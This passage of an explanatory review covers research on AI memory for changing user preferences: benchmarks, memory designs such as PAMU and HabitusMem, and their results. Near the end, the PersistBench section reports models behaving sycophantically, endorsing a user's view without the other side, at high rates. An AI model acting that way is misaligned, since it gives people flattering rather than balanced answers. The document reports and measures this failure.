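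In each test question, a model chooses between five replies. One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she says she likes to be comforted with stories and imagery. A restaurant fire and other events follow, and by November her preference in the hidden record has changed to step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for a "confidence jolt". One reply tells a story about a lone advocate walking to City Hall, which matches her old preference. The correct reply gives her three steps for the next day.

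Li and colleagues tested 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, giving each as much of the history as fit in its context window. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest at 52.8%, the average was 26.3%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Models can score below chance because the researchers kept only questions that five models had all answered wrongly without the history. This filter removed more than 90% of the candidate questions and left ones where the most obvious answer tends to be wrong.

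If wrong answers were spread evenly, 25% of them would match the outdated preference. The average was 29.2%, with 31.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and a maximum of 37.8%. Models also answered 25.1% of questions about changed preferences correctly, compared with 27.9% for unchanged ones. Both differences are small, so most errors occurred because the models were poor at working out what the user liked, whether or not it had changed.

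The share of wrong answers that matched the outdated preference also varied with the model that had written the conversations. It was 38.2% in histories by OpenAI's o3, compared with 25.7% in those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% in those by Gemini 3 Flash, both about what chance would produce. The finding that all 25 models favour outdated preferences therefore depends largely on o3's histories, which supply less than a quarter of the questions.

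A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence of a failure to update. For 200 questions, the researchers kept only the conversations that expressed the old preference, mentioned the life event or later expressed the new preference. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, answered 27.0% and 58.0% correctly, no better than with the full history. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, the scores rose to 49.0% and 69.0%. Scores also rose on the histories generated by Gemini 3 Flash. The models had often failed to infer the new preference even when given all the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra still missed about half the questions after the change was stated, so it also had trouble applying a stated preference.

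Some questions may not have a clear answer. Three annotators, who knew the user's old preference, read what the user said about the event and chose the new preference from five options. The majority agreed with the hidden record on 86.7% of 60 questions, and all three agreed with it on 42. On those 42, Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2% with the full history, but GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3%. Ambiguity may explain some of Gemini's errors but few of GPT-6 Astra's.

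Retrieval made the problem worse. On questions about changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 52.1% with the full history to 42.2% when a keyword search selected ten messages, and to about 40% with embeddings. The keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1%. Keyword search relies on shared words, and a conversation about a fire shares few with a request for confidence before a debate.

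Having a model take notes didn't solve this either. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were told to read the relevant conversations, note any changed preference, and then answer from their notes. They scored 21.5% and 42.0%, lower than when they answered from the conversations themselves. A model that doesn't see what an event implies may leave out the detail needed to work it out later.

### One user's tastes over twenty tasks

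In HorizonBench a model only chooses a reply, whereas *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that place orders and make bookings. *VitaBench 2.0* has 56 simulated users and 819 tasks, covering food delivery, local shops and restaurants, and travel. Each user has 10 to 20 tasks in date order. Before each task, the agent receives any new records of the user's conversations, searches and purchases, and the user's preferences may have changed since the previous task. About a fifth of the records are misleading or irrelevant, such as an order placed for somebody else.

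The researchers compared three ways of giving an agent this history. In the first, the agent reads all of it. In the second, the model keeps a summary of up to 4,096 tokens and rewrites it after each new batch of records, with instructions to keep what is still valid, update what the new records contradict and add what is new. In the third, software splits the records into 512-token pieces and retrieves up to eight whose embeddings are closest to the request. The table gives the average success rate over four runs for some of the models.

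| Model | Full history | Rewritten summary | Retrieved records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.3% | 45.4% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 47.2% | 44.9% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 42.1% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.1% | 37.8% | 32.0% |
| o4-mini | 21.0% | 27.0% | 26.1% |

The strongest models did best with the full history, while several weaker ones did better with a summary, perhaps because they had trouble finding what mattered in so much text. All three conditions gave the agents some memory of the user, so the table doesn't show how much they gained from having it.

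Chen and colleagues show where the designs differ by following one user, A891207, a 26-year-old woman in the Chinese city of Jinzhou. In March 2027 she switches from spicy food to light Cantonese cooking, in the summer she says she loves durian, and later she stops eating pork. She also has a standing preference for delivery merchants rated 4.3 or higher.

By subtask 13, in June, the model had recorded in its summary that she had "fully switched" to light Cantonese food, but retrieval returned her 2026 orders for spicy hotpot and noodles. These were accurate records of what she had bought, but nothing marked them as outdated.

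In subtask 17, set in September, she asks for a bowl of room-temperature Cantonese *tong sui*, a sweet soup. She doesn't mention durian or merchant ratings. Two shops sell durian *tong sui* under the same description, one rated 5.0 and the other 4.0. The agent with the summary and the agent with the full history both chose the shop rated 5.0. The agent with retrieved records remembered the durian but not the rating rule. It never checked the rating, ordered from the shop rated 4.0 and received a reward of 0.

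In December, subtask 20 was to buy scissors. The summary still contained the rating rule and a newer rule allowing 35 minutes for this kind of delivery. Retrieval returned only an older 30-minute limit and missed both rules, because a request for scissors doesn't resemble a record about ratings. The agent happened to choose a shop rated 4.7 and passed anyway.

Across her 20 subtasks, reward was 0.18 higher with the summary than with retrieval. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to stored entries that the search didn't retrieve. The example favours the summary more than the benchmark as a whole does, since Claude Opus 4.6's average gap was only 0.024. The failed order also had little to do with changing preferences, because the agent missed a rule that had stayed the same throughout. The closest match for that request was a spicy Sichuan order from 2023, but it did no harm because she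 had asked for Cantonese food.

### How rare changes disappear in an average

Most of the preference changes in VitaBench 2.0 are additions, which don't make an old note wrong. The average user has 48.4 changes, of which 36.1 add a preference, 7.5 remove one and 4.8 modify one. An agent that only added notes could therefore handle about three quarters of them. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) focus on additions in *PERMA*, where events either introduce a preference or add detail to one. They argue that tests of isolated, fixed preferences overestimate how well agents retrieve preferences, because finding a single statement is enough to answer each question.

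How common changes are outside these invented histories is harder to establish. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, started from more than a million social-media interactions, such as likes and skipped posts, collected over 30 days. They tracked how the attention of 200 users to different categories of content rose and fell, and sorted 1,554 sustained trajectories into four classes:

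- **Reinforced (77%):** the user keeps returning to the category.
- **Diminishing (13%):** interest fades.
- **Emerging (8%):** a new interest grows.
- **Bursty (1%):** interest spikes briefly.

These percentages are only a rough guide to how often preferences change. To protect privacy, the source data pool about ten people with similar interests and draw each "user" from the pool, which probably smooths out sudden changes in any one person. A month is also a short period. The categories can hide changes within them too. If someone gave up pork but kept watching cooking videos, their interest in cooking could still count as reinforced.

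Even so, the figures show why a test with a realistic mixture can mislead. Suppose 13% of its questions concern preferences that have faded and 87% concern preferences that still hold. An agent that follows its old notes perfectly and never revises them scores 87%. Another agent notices 80% of the changes but wrongly revises 15% of the stable preferences. It scores

0.87 × 0.85 + 0.13 × 0.80 ≈ 0.84,

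or 84%. The overall score puts the agent that never notices a change ahead of the one that usually does. A test has to report the two groups separately, or include many more changes than real users would have, as HorizonBench does with 59% of its questions.

Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 scored about the same overall with a written summary of the user (49.4%) as with Mem0, a system that retrieves short, dated facts (48.8%). But on questions asked after a temporary interest, such as planning a cruise, had expired, it scored about 80% with the summary and 56.9% with Mem0. It relied on the expired interest in 25.7% of its answers with the summary and 51.4% with Mem0.

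A similar problem can arise in the marking of a single answer. Most tests check whether the right information is present, so an answer that mixes current and outdated facts can get full marks. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, propose a score that subtracts a penalty:

FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ(1 − FAA)).

MPA is the share of required facts that the answer includes, FAA is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out, and λ is the share of all checked facts that are outdated. An answer that includes all three required facts and one of two outdated facts scores 1 under ordinary marking. With λ = 2/5 and FAA = 1/2, its FAMA score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

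They applied this to six memory systems on simulated histories lasting a week, a month or a quarter. The average penalty grew from 18.2 points for a week to 29.5 for a quarter, out of a possible 300 points over three kinds of task. The penalty also changed how the systems ranked. On the monthly histories, MemoryOS led Nemori by 112.8 points to 105.4 under ordinary marking, but trailed by 84.4 to 90.0 after the penalty. Uddin and colleagues traced 16 of the 25 wrong recommendations they examined to outdated memories. In one, the agent suggested a historical biography to a reader who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction.

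### What simulated users can and cannot show

Researchers simulate users because real conversations rarely record when a preference changed or what caused it. A chat log may show that someone asked for stories in September and plans in December, but not whether a fire, a new job or the topic caused the change. In a simulation, researchers know when and why a preference changed because they set the change themselves. They can also run experiments that would be impossible with real histories, such as repeating six months of conversation with one extra sentence.

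However, the answer is only as reliable as the language model that produced it. In Mei Ling Chen's case, the model generated a preference for step-by-step plans from her experiences, but another person with the same experiences might have wanted stories even more. The large difference between o3's histories and the others also shows that a result can depend on which model simulates the user. If researchers use only one, they can't tell whether a result reflects a weakness in the assistant or a tendency of the model that wrote the histories.

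Uddin and colleagues think real use is at least as hard as their simulation, since real people are more ambiguous and contradict themselves. A system that can't track clearly scripted updates probably won't cope with vaguer ones. But simulations can also be harder than real use. HorizonBench keeps only questions that several models couldn't answer without the history, and it doesn't let the assistant ask what the user wants. A real user who received a story instead of a plan could say so, and an assistant that learned from the correction might make the mistake only once. Claude Opus 4.5's score of 52.8% therefore isn't an estimate of how often it would satisfy a real person.

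Tests with simulated users also can't measure how much it bothers people when an assistant follows an outdated preference. A benchmark marks a story as wrong when the simulated user's hidden preference is for a plan, but a real user might find either reply helpful. Only the user can judge that, and few studies have collected users' judgments. In CAPTURE's study, real people labeled their own preferences, but the study lasted only two to three weeks, which left little time for a lasting change.

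## Recording whether and where a preference still holds

A plain note such as "likes long answers" can't show that the user has lately been asking for shorter ones, or wants long answers only at work. Two systems try to record such changes and limits. PAMU stores each preference as a number that it updates based on recent conversation, while HabitusMem describes each preference in a written record.

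### Preferences as moving averages

Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, built PAMU as an addition to existing memory systems. After each turn of a conversation, it scores five aspects of style: tone, emotion, answer length, information density and formality. It then keeps two averages of each score. If p_t is the score at turn t, the sliding-window average is the mean of the last W turns:

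SW_t = (p_{t−W+1} + … + p_t) / W.

The exponential moving average mixes the new score with the previous average:

EMA_t = β·EMA_{t−1} + (1 − β)·p_t,

where β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old turns fade. The window forgets a turn completely once W newer ones have arrived, while the exponential average keeps a shrinking trace of every turn. PAMU combines the two as

w_t = λ·SW_t + (1 − λ)·EMA_t,

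where λ is the weight on the window. It turns the result into a label (low below 0.33, high from 0.66, medium in between) and adds an instruction such as "Length: brief" to the model's prompt. For tone and emotion, it averages the probabilities of the possible categories and picks the likeliest.

Suppose a user's length score has been 0.8 for a long time, so both averages are 0.8. The user then starts asking for short answers and gets them, and the score drops to 0.2. Take W = 4, β = 0.8 and λ = 0.5. After one short answer,

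SW = (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.65,
EMA = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68,

and the combined score is 0.665, which still counts as "long". It falls to 0.54 ("medium") after two short answers and 0.32 ("brief") after four. If the first short answer was a one-off and the score returns to 0.8, the combined score never drops below 0.665 and the label stays the same.

Other settings shift the balance between adapting quickly and ignoring exceptions:

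| Settings | Short answers until "medium" | Short answers until "brief" | Lowest score after one odd request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W = 2, β = 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 (medium) |
| W = 4, β = 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 0.67 (long) |
| W = 8, β = 0.9 | 3 | 8 | 0.73 (long) |

With the fastest settings, one odd request also shortens the next answer, even though the user wants long ones again. With the slowest settings, a user whose preference has lastingly changed waits eight turns for the right label. Shortening the window alone doesn't help much. With W = 2 and β = 0.8, one odd request changes the label to "medium", but a lasting change still takes four turns to reach "brief" because the exponential average keeps the score high.

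PAMU also checks for sudden changes using the gap between the two averages, |SW_t − EMA_t|, relative to how much they vary. In the example with W = 4, the raw gap is 0.084 after two turns of a lasting change. Three turns after a single odd request, it reaches 0.089, because the exponential average recovers while the odd turn is still in the window. A threshold on the raw gap low enough to catch the lasting change within two turns would therefore also give a false alarm after the odd request.

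A more basic problem is that PAMU computes the length score from the assistant's own answers, so the score stays high if the assistant keeps writing long answers to someone who wants short ones.

### What PAMU's results measure

Sun and colleagues added PAMU to four memory systems and tested them on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. They measured F1, the overlap in words between the model's answer and a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. With the model LLaMA-7B, PAMU raised F1 on questions about time from 17.6 to 23.2 for the A-MEM system and from 11.1 to 17.5 for MemGPT. On the other two kinds of question, it changed F1 by less than two points in every case and lowered it in one.

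LoCoMo doesn't test preference change. Maharana, Lee and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2024). They generated conversations between pairs of simulated characters and had people edit them for consistency. None of LoCoMo's five question types asks about a preference that has changed. *ATANT v1.1* (2026), a review of memory benchmarks, likewise finds that LoCoMo doesn't test whether a newer fact has replaced an older one. LoCoMo's questions also ask for facts, whereas PAMU tracks style. PAMU's instructions may simply have made the wording of the answers closer to that of the reference answers.

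The paper's ablations, which remove one part of the system at a time, support this reading. With the style profile fixed after the first five turns, A-MEM's average of F1 and a similar overlap score was 19.5, compared with 16.1 without PAMU and 22.4 with the full version. So more than half of the gain came without updating the profile. When PAMU used only one of its two averages, A-MEM did worse than without PAMU, and the paper doesn't explain why.

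The most direct evidence is a single five-turn conversation. The user first asks for something short and funny, then says the next task is serious and asks for a thorough explanation of quantum computing. Ten human judges rated the fit of the replies 4.5 out of 5 with PAMU and 2.2 without it. But the user had stated the change outright, so an assistant needed only the latest message to detect it. Averaging could also delay the assistant's adjustment. With the settings from the worked example, averaging the paper's length scores gives 0.35 when the user asks for the thorough explanation, which is barely "medium".

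Moving averages suit qualities such as length, which have many intermediate values and show up in every turn. They suit lunch orders less well, because if a user gives up pork, an average halfway between "eats pork" and "doesn't eat pork" doesn't help the agent choose a meal.

### Beliefs with evidence, scope and status

*HabitusMem* treats memory as what the assistant believes about the user, given everything the user has said and done. Let z_t be the user's true preferences at time t, which the assistant can't see, and o_t the latest observation, such as an order. The belief b_t assigns a probability to each possible z_t, and each observation updates it:

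b_t(z_t) ∝ p(o_t | z_t) · ∫ p(z_t | z_{t−1}) b_{t−1}(z_{t−1}) dz_{t−1}.

The integral adjusts the old belief for the chance that the preferences have changed since. The first factor then gives more weight to the preferences that make the new observation likely.

Suppose the assistant starts out certain that a user eats pork, but allows a 2% chance before each lunch that they have given it up for good. A pork eater orders a pork-free lunch one time in ten, and someone who has given it up always does. After one pork-free lunch, the probability that the user has given up pork is

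0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 17%.

After a second tofu order the probability is 70%, and after a third it is 96%. But if the first lunch was with a vegetarian colleague, and the user would have ordered tofu whether or not their preference had changed, the probability stays at 2% after that order. A moving average doesn't account for who was at lunch, so it would count that order like any other.

HabitusMem doesn't calculate these probabilities. The equation only guides the design, and a language model expresses the belief in words. (A different system, in *Belief Memory* (2026), does store competing conclusions with numerical probabilities.) Each HabitusMem record has four fields: a claim, the evidence for it, its scope and its status. In the lunch example, the records might eventually look like this:

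| Claim | Evidence | Scope | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likes spicy food | 20 orders | Always | Active |
| Orders spicy pork noodles | 20 orders, the last on 29 May | Weekday lunches | Superseded |
| Orders tofu | One order on 14 May | Lunch with a vegetarian colleague | Active |
| Does not eat pork | Message on 2 June | Always | Active |
| Likes desserts | Message on 3 March; asked to forget it on 5 June | Always | Retracted |

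The assistant adds every message and order to a raw log. When a request arrives, a separate model, the writer, reads the request and part of the log and produces the relevant records. The agent acts on these records without seeing the log. The writer keeps nothing between requests, so a belief changes only when the writer reads new evidence and describes it differently. Mistakes in one set of records therefore don't carry over into the next, whereas they can when an agent repeatedly rewrites its own notes.

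After the first few lunches, the writer can record a belief that the user orders spicy pork noodles, citing the orders as evidence. The tofu order on 14 May doesn't contradict this belief if the writer limits its scope to lunch with the colleague. An unexplained tofu order should weaken the pork belief, but the record has no field for a probability, so the writer can only cite the order as evidence. When the user says they no longer eat pork, the writer marks the old preference as superseded and adds the new one.

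"Retracted" means that the user has asked the assistant to stop using a preference, though they may still hold it. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the assistant to forget their love of modernist architecture. The retracted record still includes this preference, which helps the assistant recognise and reject three suggestions that refer to it in different words. However, this means the assistant still stores information the user asked it to forget.

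The writer also has to choose which beliefs are relevant to each request. For "get me lunch", it should include the user's taste for spicy food, the ban on pork and the delivery address, but leave out the tofu. For a train ticket, it should leave out all food preferences. None of this changes the saved routine "reorder the usual".

### How well the records work

The researchers trained the writer, a version of Qwen3.5-9B, on examples from PersonaMem-v2, a benchmark of simulated users, some of whom change their preferences or ask the assistant to forget them. They tested it on 5,000 new multiple-choice questions from the same benchmark and on 771 ordering and booking tasks from VitaBench 2.0. Two larger models, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, served as the agents.

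| Memory | PersonaMem-v2 accuracy, Qwen | PersonaMem-v2 accuracy, DeepSeek | VitaBench 2.0 reward, Qwen | VitaBench 2.0 reward, DeepSeek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.6% | 26.6% | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| Full history | 56.9% | 52.7% | 0.338 | 0.312 |
| Retrieved passages | 46.0% | 39.1% | 0.286 | 0.225 |
| Rewritten summary | 48.4% | 43.8% | 0.314 | 0.312 |
| Mem0 | 47.0% | 41.2% | 0.284 | 0.264 |
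| A-MEM | 48.9% | 40.8% | 0.296 | 0.317 |
| MemListener | 41.8% | 37.6% | 0.220 | 0.242 |
| HabitusMem | 53.7% | 48.4% | 0.329 | 0.357 |

HabitusMem did best among the systems that shorten the history, though it was the only one with a writer trained on PersonaMem-v2. Reading the full history still gave higher accuracy on that benchmark. On VitaBench 2.0, HabitusMem beat the full history with DeepSeek but not on average with Qwen. The paper reports that, with Qwen, HabitusMem completed 13.10% of tasks in all four attempts, compared with 12.97% for the full history, but that is a difference of one task.

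A perfect record of the user's preferences wouldn't have solved most of these tasks. Agents given a profile of the user's true preferences earned an average reward of only 0.333 with Qwen and 0.384 with DeepSeek, so many failures must have come from errors in carrying out the orders and bookings.

Memory also lowered accuracy in some cases. On PersonaMem-v2's knowledge questions, Qwen scored 64.4% with no memory and 51.9% with the full history, which apparently distracted it. With HabitusMem it scored 64.9%, probably because HabitusMem's writer left out most irrelevant information. MemListener lowered Qwen's overall accuracy on the benchmark.

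The researchers removed parts of HabitusMem to find the source of its advantage. It was trained on four tasks: writing records directly from a history, updating them as new evidence arrives, selecting records for a question, and selecting the exact details needed for an action.

| Version | Accuracy, Qwen | Accuracy, DeepSeek |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete system | 53.7% | 48.4% |
| Writer doesn't see the request | 40.0% | 33.9% |
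| No training in direct writing | 38.7% | 34.8% |
| No training in updating | 54.4% | 47.3% |
| No training in selecting for questions | 54.3% | 47.8% |
| No training in selecting for actions | 54.3% | 47.9% |
| Training in direct writing only | 55.3% | 48.7% |
| No evidence, scope or status fields | 52.4% | 46.5% |

Training in direct writing and letting the writer see the request mattered most. Removing either one made Qwen do worse than it did with no memory. The evidence, scope and status fields, the design's central idea, added less than two points. On VitaBench 2.0, removing them made no statistically significant difference with DeepSeek, and Qwen completed a larger share of tasks in all four attempts without them (17.3%). Training in updating made little difference to accuracy, and the writer trained only in direct writing scored slightly higher than the complete system. The three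 additional training tasks helped agents act, raising the average reward on VitaBench 2.0 by 3.3 points out of 100 with Qwen and 4.5 with DeepSeek. But an untrained writer that saw the request gave Qwen a higher reward (0.341) than the trained one did, although it did much worse with DeepSeek.

PersonaMem-v2 may not be a demanding test of updating. The writer read only the beginning of each history, a median of about 7,100 tokens, while the full histories had a median of about 31,900. When the writer read mostly recent interactions instead, Qwen's accuracy fell by three points. Accuracy should have risen if most questions depended on late changes.

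A smaller test covered scope and status directly, with ten questions for each situation. When a preference applied only with a partner and the user was alone, Qwen answered all ten correctly using the full records and seven using plain text. DeepSeek answered only two correctly, even though its records stated the scope correctly. When a new preference had replaced the old one, both agents answered nine correctly. When the user had asked the assistant to forget a preference, Qwen answered one correctly and DeepSeek two, although the writer had marked all ten records as retracted.

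The records are short, with a median of 515 tokens, or about 1/62 of the full history. The total input to both models is larger, about a quarter of the full history, because the model that writes the records has to reread its part of the log for each new request. Writing the records took about 17 seconds per request on one graphics processor, and the final training stage took 76 processor-hours.

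### The case for keeping the raw history

An assistant could skip the records and let a strong model work out the current preference from what the user said and did. Bao, Zhang and colleagues tested a simple version of this in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026). They split the raw history into short passages, retrieved the 128 closest to the question and had a second model pick the best 15. In six of seven settings, this outscored every memory system they compared it with.

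They also examined how Mem0, which can add, update or delete notes, handled the LoCoMo conversations. Only 1.9% of its 33,902 decisions changed or removed an existing note. When the researchers stopped it from updating or deleting notes, its accuracy rose from 67.4% to 69.4%. This shows that needless edits can do harm, but LoCoMo doesn't test changed preferences, so the result is little evidence about whether edits help when, for example, a user gives up pork.

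Their results on MEME, a benchmark in which facts do change, are more informative. Some of its questions involve a change that affects other facts. Given all the relevant evidence in order, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 82% of these correctly, compared with 2% for the older GPT-4o-mini. A strong model can therefore often work out the current state without labels. But DeepSeek answered only 4% correctly when it relied on the 15 retrieved passages, and 48% when it had the whole history. None of the memory systems reached 10%. Li and colleagues similarly found that every model they tested on HorizonBench scored lower with each retrieval method than with the full history.

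Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, compared six memory systems with raw-history retrieval, using the same search method and amount of retrieved text. On questions about updated facts in one benchmark, the best raw-history method scored 88.9% and the best memory system 79.2%. Prepared memories helped mainly when the answering model was very small or could receive only a few hundred tokens. They also helped agents recognise questions that the history couldn't answer. Preparing them took from about one minute to more than three and a half hours per conversation, depending on the system and benchmark.

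Sending the full history each time avoids the retrieval problem but costs more. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) found that GPT-5-mini answered 69.8% of PersonaMem-v2 questions correctly with the full history and 62.5% with facts extracted by Mem0. For a history of 100,000 tokens, using the extracted facts became cheaper after about ten questions, even with a 90% discount on resent text. This calculation assumes that the system extracts the facts only once, so it doesn't apply to HabitusMem, which writes new records for every request.

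Neither Bao and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested HabitusMem. A raw log also has weaknesses, since the agent still has to infer which preference replaced which. *TransMem* (2026) is designed to avoid this step by storing the change itself. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, agents that kept notes in files followed changes better than agents with retrieval-based memory, but they still applied preferences in the wrong contexts. A scope label addresses that problem if the agent follows it.

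These results favour letting a strong model read the whole history when it can. Records such as HabitusMem's are more useful when the history is too long or the agent has to write its own answer instead of choosing from a list. When agents wrote their own answers to PersonaMem-v2 questions, a judge model scored Qwen's answers 0.227 with the full history, 0.256 with no memory and 0.326 with HabitusMem. (The judge and the model that writes HabitusMem's records were both based on Qwen3.5-9B, which may have favoured HabitusMem.) Even an agent that uses records should keep the raw log, because the model that writes them needs it to correct mistakes.

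Records can also supply details that a request leaves out. In one VitaBench 2.0 task, a user asks for dog food without naming a brand, flavour, size or address. HabitusMem's records listed all four details, and gave chicken as the current flavour and beef as the one the user planned to buy next. The shop had no chicken, so the agent ordered beef. It completed the task in all four attempts.

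## Remembered preferences that are ignored or misapplied

An agent can have an accurate, up-to-date note about a user and still ignore or misapply it. It may overlook the user's pollen allergy when it plans a picnic, or add jokes to a letter to a court because the user enjoys them.

### Recalling a preference and acting on it

An assistant that suggests a picnic in a meadow to someone with hay fever may have no record of the allergy, or may have one and fail to use it. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested recall and use separately on the same 1,000 preferences, 20 for each of 50 simulated users. The recall test asked about the preference directly, with questions such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The action test made an ordinary request that didn't mention the preference but should be affected by it, such as where to go for a spring picnic and what to pack.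 GPT-5 compared each action-test answer with one written without any memory, and passed it only if it took the preference into account in a way the other didn't.

Each preference appeared in the user's history in one of three ways:

- **Stated directly:** the user tells the assistant about getting hay fever every spring.
- **Mentioned in passing:** the user wants help with an email that happens to mention sneezing and proposes meeting at a tea house instead of the park.
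- **Implied:** the user describes watery eyes on windy days among blossoms and asks for tablets that don't cause drowsiness, but never mentions an allergy.

The researchers compared 16 systems. Four were models that read each user's whole history, about 30,000 tokens. The other twelve used GPT-4o-mini to write the answers. Of these, one found passages by keyword, three found them by embedding, four kept structured stores of facts, and four let the model manage its own memory. The last column of the table covers only preferences the system had recalled, and its figures are averaged over the three ways of expressing them.

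| System | Recalled, stated directly | Recalled, mentioned in passing | Recalled, implied | Acted on, if recalled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, whole history | 99.3% | 49.0% | 80.4% | about two thirds |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, whole history | 99.5% | 56.1% | 80.9% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o, whole history | 99.0% | 37.2% | 60.7% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole history | 83.7% | 9.1% | 11.3% | 16.3% |
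| Keyword search | 86.7% | 16.8% | 13.7% | 17.2% |
| Embedding search (OpenAI's larger model) | 97.6% | 20.0% | 39.7% | 31.8% |
| Mem0 (structured store) | 97.7% | 30.9% | 52.3% | 54.6% |
| Self-RAG (model manages retrieval) | 94.2% | 25.0% | 53.8% | 35.3% |

Even the best system failed to act on about a third of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini acted on them more than three times as often with Mem0, probably because a few extracted facts are easier to use than a long history. But Zep, a store that builds a graph of linked facts, recalled only 52.9% of directly stated preferences, far fewer than GPT-4o-mini recalled by reading the full history.

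The action test is also somewhat noisy. Zep recalled 2.3% of the preferences mentioned in passing but passed the action test for 10.8% of them, so some answers must pass by luck or because the judge made an error.

Feng and colleagues conclude that agents are worst at using health preferences, where mistakes could do the most harm, but their figures support this only for the weaker models. Mem0 with GPT-4o-mini acted on 44.8% of the health preferences it recalled, compared with 58.4% of neutral ones, such as enjoying a quiet cup of tea in the morning. The two strongest models acted on health preferences more often than neutral ones. Gemini acted on 61.8% of health preferences and 51.6% of neutral ones, and Claude on 71.3% and 57.1%.

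To find out why recalled preferences had no effect, the researchers reran the 722 cases in which Mem0 had passed the recall test but failed the action test. They first gave GPT-4o-mini the conversation that had revealed the preference. This fixed 31% of the cases, where the search had failed to find the right information. Replacing the conversation with one plain sentence, such as "This user has a pollen allergy", fixed another 53%, where the model had not worked out the preference from the conversation. In the remaining 16%, the model ignored even the plain sentence.

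When the user had stated the preference directly, failed searches accounted for 49% of the cases. A search can miss a note about hay fever when the user asks for a picnic spot, because that request resembles the note less than a question about allergies would. Most of the gap between recall and action therefore arose before the model had the preference in a usable form. The 16% may be too low for real assistants, because a single sentence about the user is a strong hint to use it, and a real assistant may receive dozens of them.

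### Personal style in formal letters

The preference should have mattered to every request in that test, so an agent could do very well by working every preference into every reply. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models also leave a preference out when they should. Ten models were given the stored profiles of ten simulated users and asked to write to third parties such as banks, lawyers and tax officials. Each profile had about 152 entries, five of which were preferences about how the assistant should write: its role, style, tone, use of markers such as emojis, and the user's nickname.

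Only some of these preferences suit a formal letter. When writing to a US tax agent about a discrepancy, for example, the model should keep the user's preferred bold type but drop the humorous tone. Three of the researchers labelled each case independently, and the benchmark includes only the cases they all agreed on.

The ten models applied between 38% and 86% of the preferences they should have left out. One opened a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" Another presented the details of a legal dispute as a school newsletter. Nicknames and emojis were especially hard to suppress. All ten models could list all of the user's preferences when asked, so poor recall doesn't explain why they applied the wrong ones.

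Misplaced preferences also made some letters less useful. On a five-point scale of how fully a letter did its job, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 4.9 without the preferences to 3.7 with them. GPT-5.2 scored just over 4.9 with and without them, even though it misapplied 41% of unsuitable preferences.

### Leaks into other topics and agreement with the user

Memories can also distort answers to the user's own questions. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on two such failures. The first is leakage, where a memory from one part of the user's life affects an answer about another. In one item, the user asks for documentaries about deep-sea exploration. The memories include a near-drowning while scuba diving, which left the user afraid of deep water. Models mentioned this fear when they should only have recommended documentaries.

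The second failure is sycophancy, or agreeing with the user at the expense of an accurate or balanced answer. One simulated user is a lead software engineer who considers daily stand-up meetings a form of micromanagement and prefers a summary email at the end of the day. The user asks for a proposal for an engineering team's daily workflow, without mentioning meetings. Models tended to cite the user's experience and endorse their view without giving the other side.

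The benchmark has 200 items for each failure and another 100 in which the model should use its memories. A judge model scored the answers. For leakage and sycophancy, the main results count an item as a failure if any of three attempts failed, which makes the rates much higher than those for single answers. The table gives both rates. "Useful memories missed" includes items where the model used only some of the relevant memories.

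| Model | Leakage, one attempt | Leakage, any of three | Sycophancy, one attempt | Sycophancy, any of three | Useful memories missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 4.0% | 36.0% | 59.0% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 18.0% | 76.0% | 87.5% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 7.0% | 13.0% | 69.5% | 88.0% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.5% | 59.5% | 95.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 55.0% | 86.0% | 99.0% | 100% | 5% |
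| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 76.0% | 91.0% | 96.0% | 100% | 12% |
| Median of all 18 | 28% | 53% | 87% | 98% | 16.5% |

These rates don't show how often memories cause failures in ordinary use. The researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then kept those that also made other models fail. But the memories do cause most of the failures. When five models answered the sycophancy questions without memories, they failed about 30% of the time on average.

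People may also disagree about which uses of memory are helpful. Some people with a fear of deep water might welcome a warning about a documentary, and an engineer who asks for a workflow may want one that reflects their views. A person who checked 52 of the judge model's leakage verdicts agreed with only 68% of those marked as failures. In a check of 50 sycophancy verdicts, the figure was 83%.

### Preferences that change tool settings

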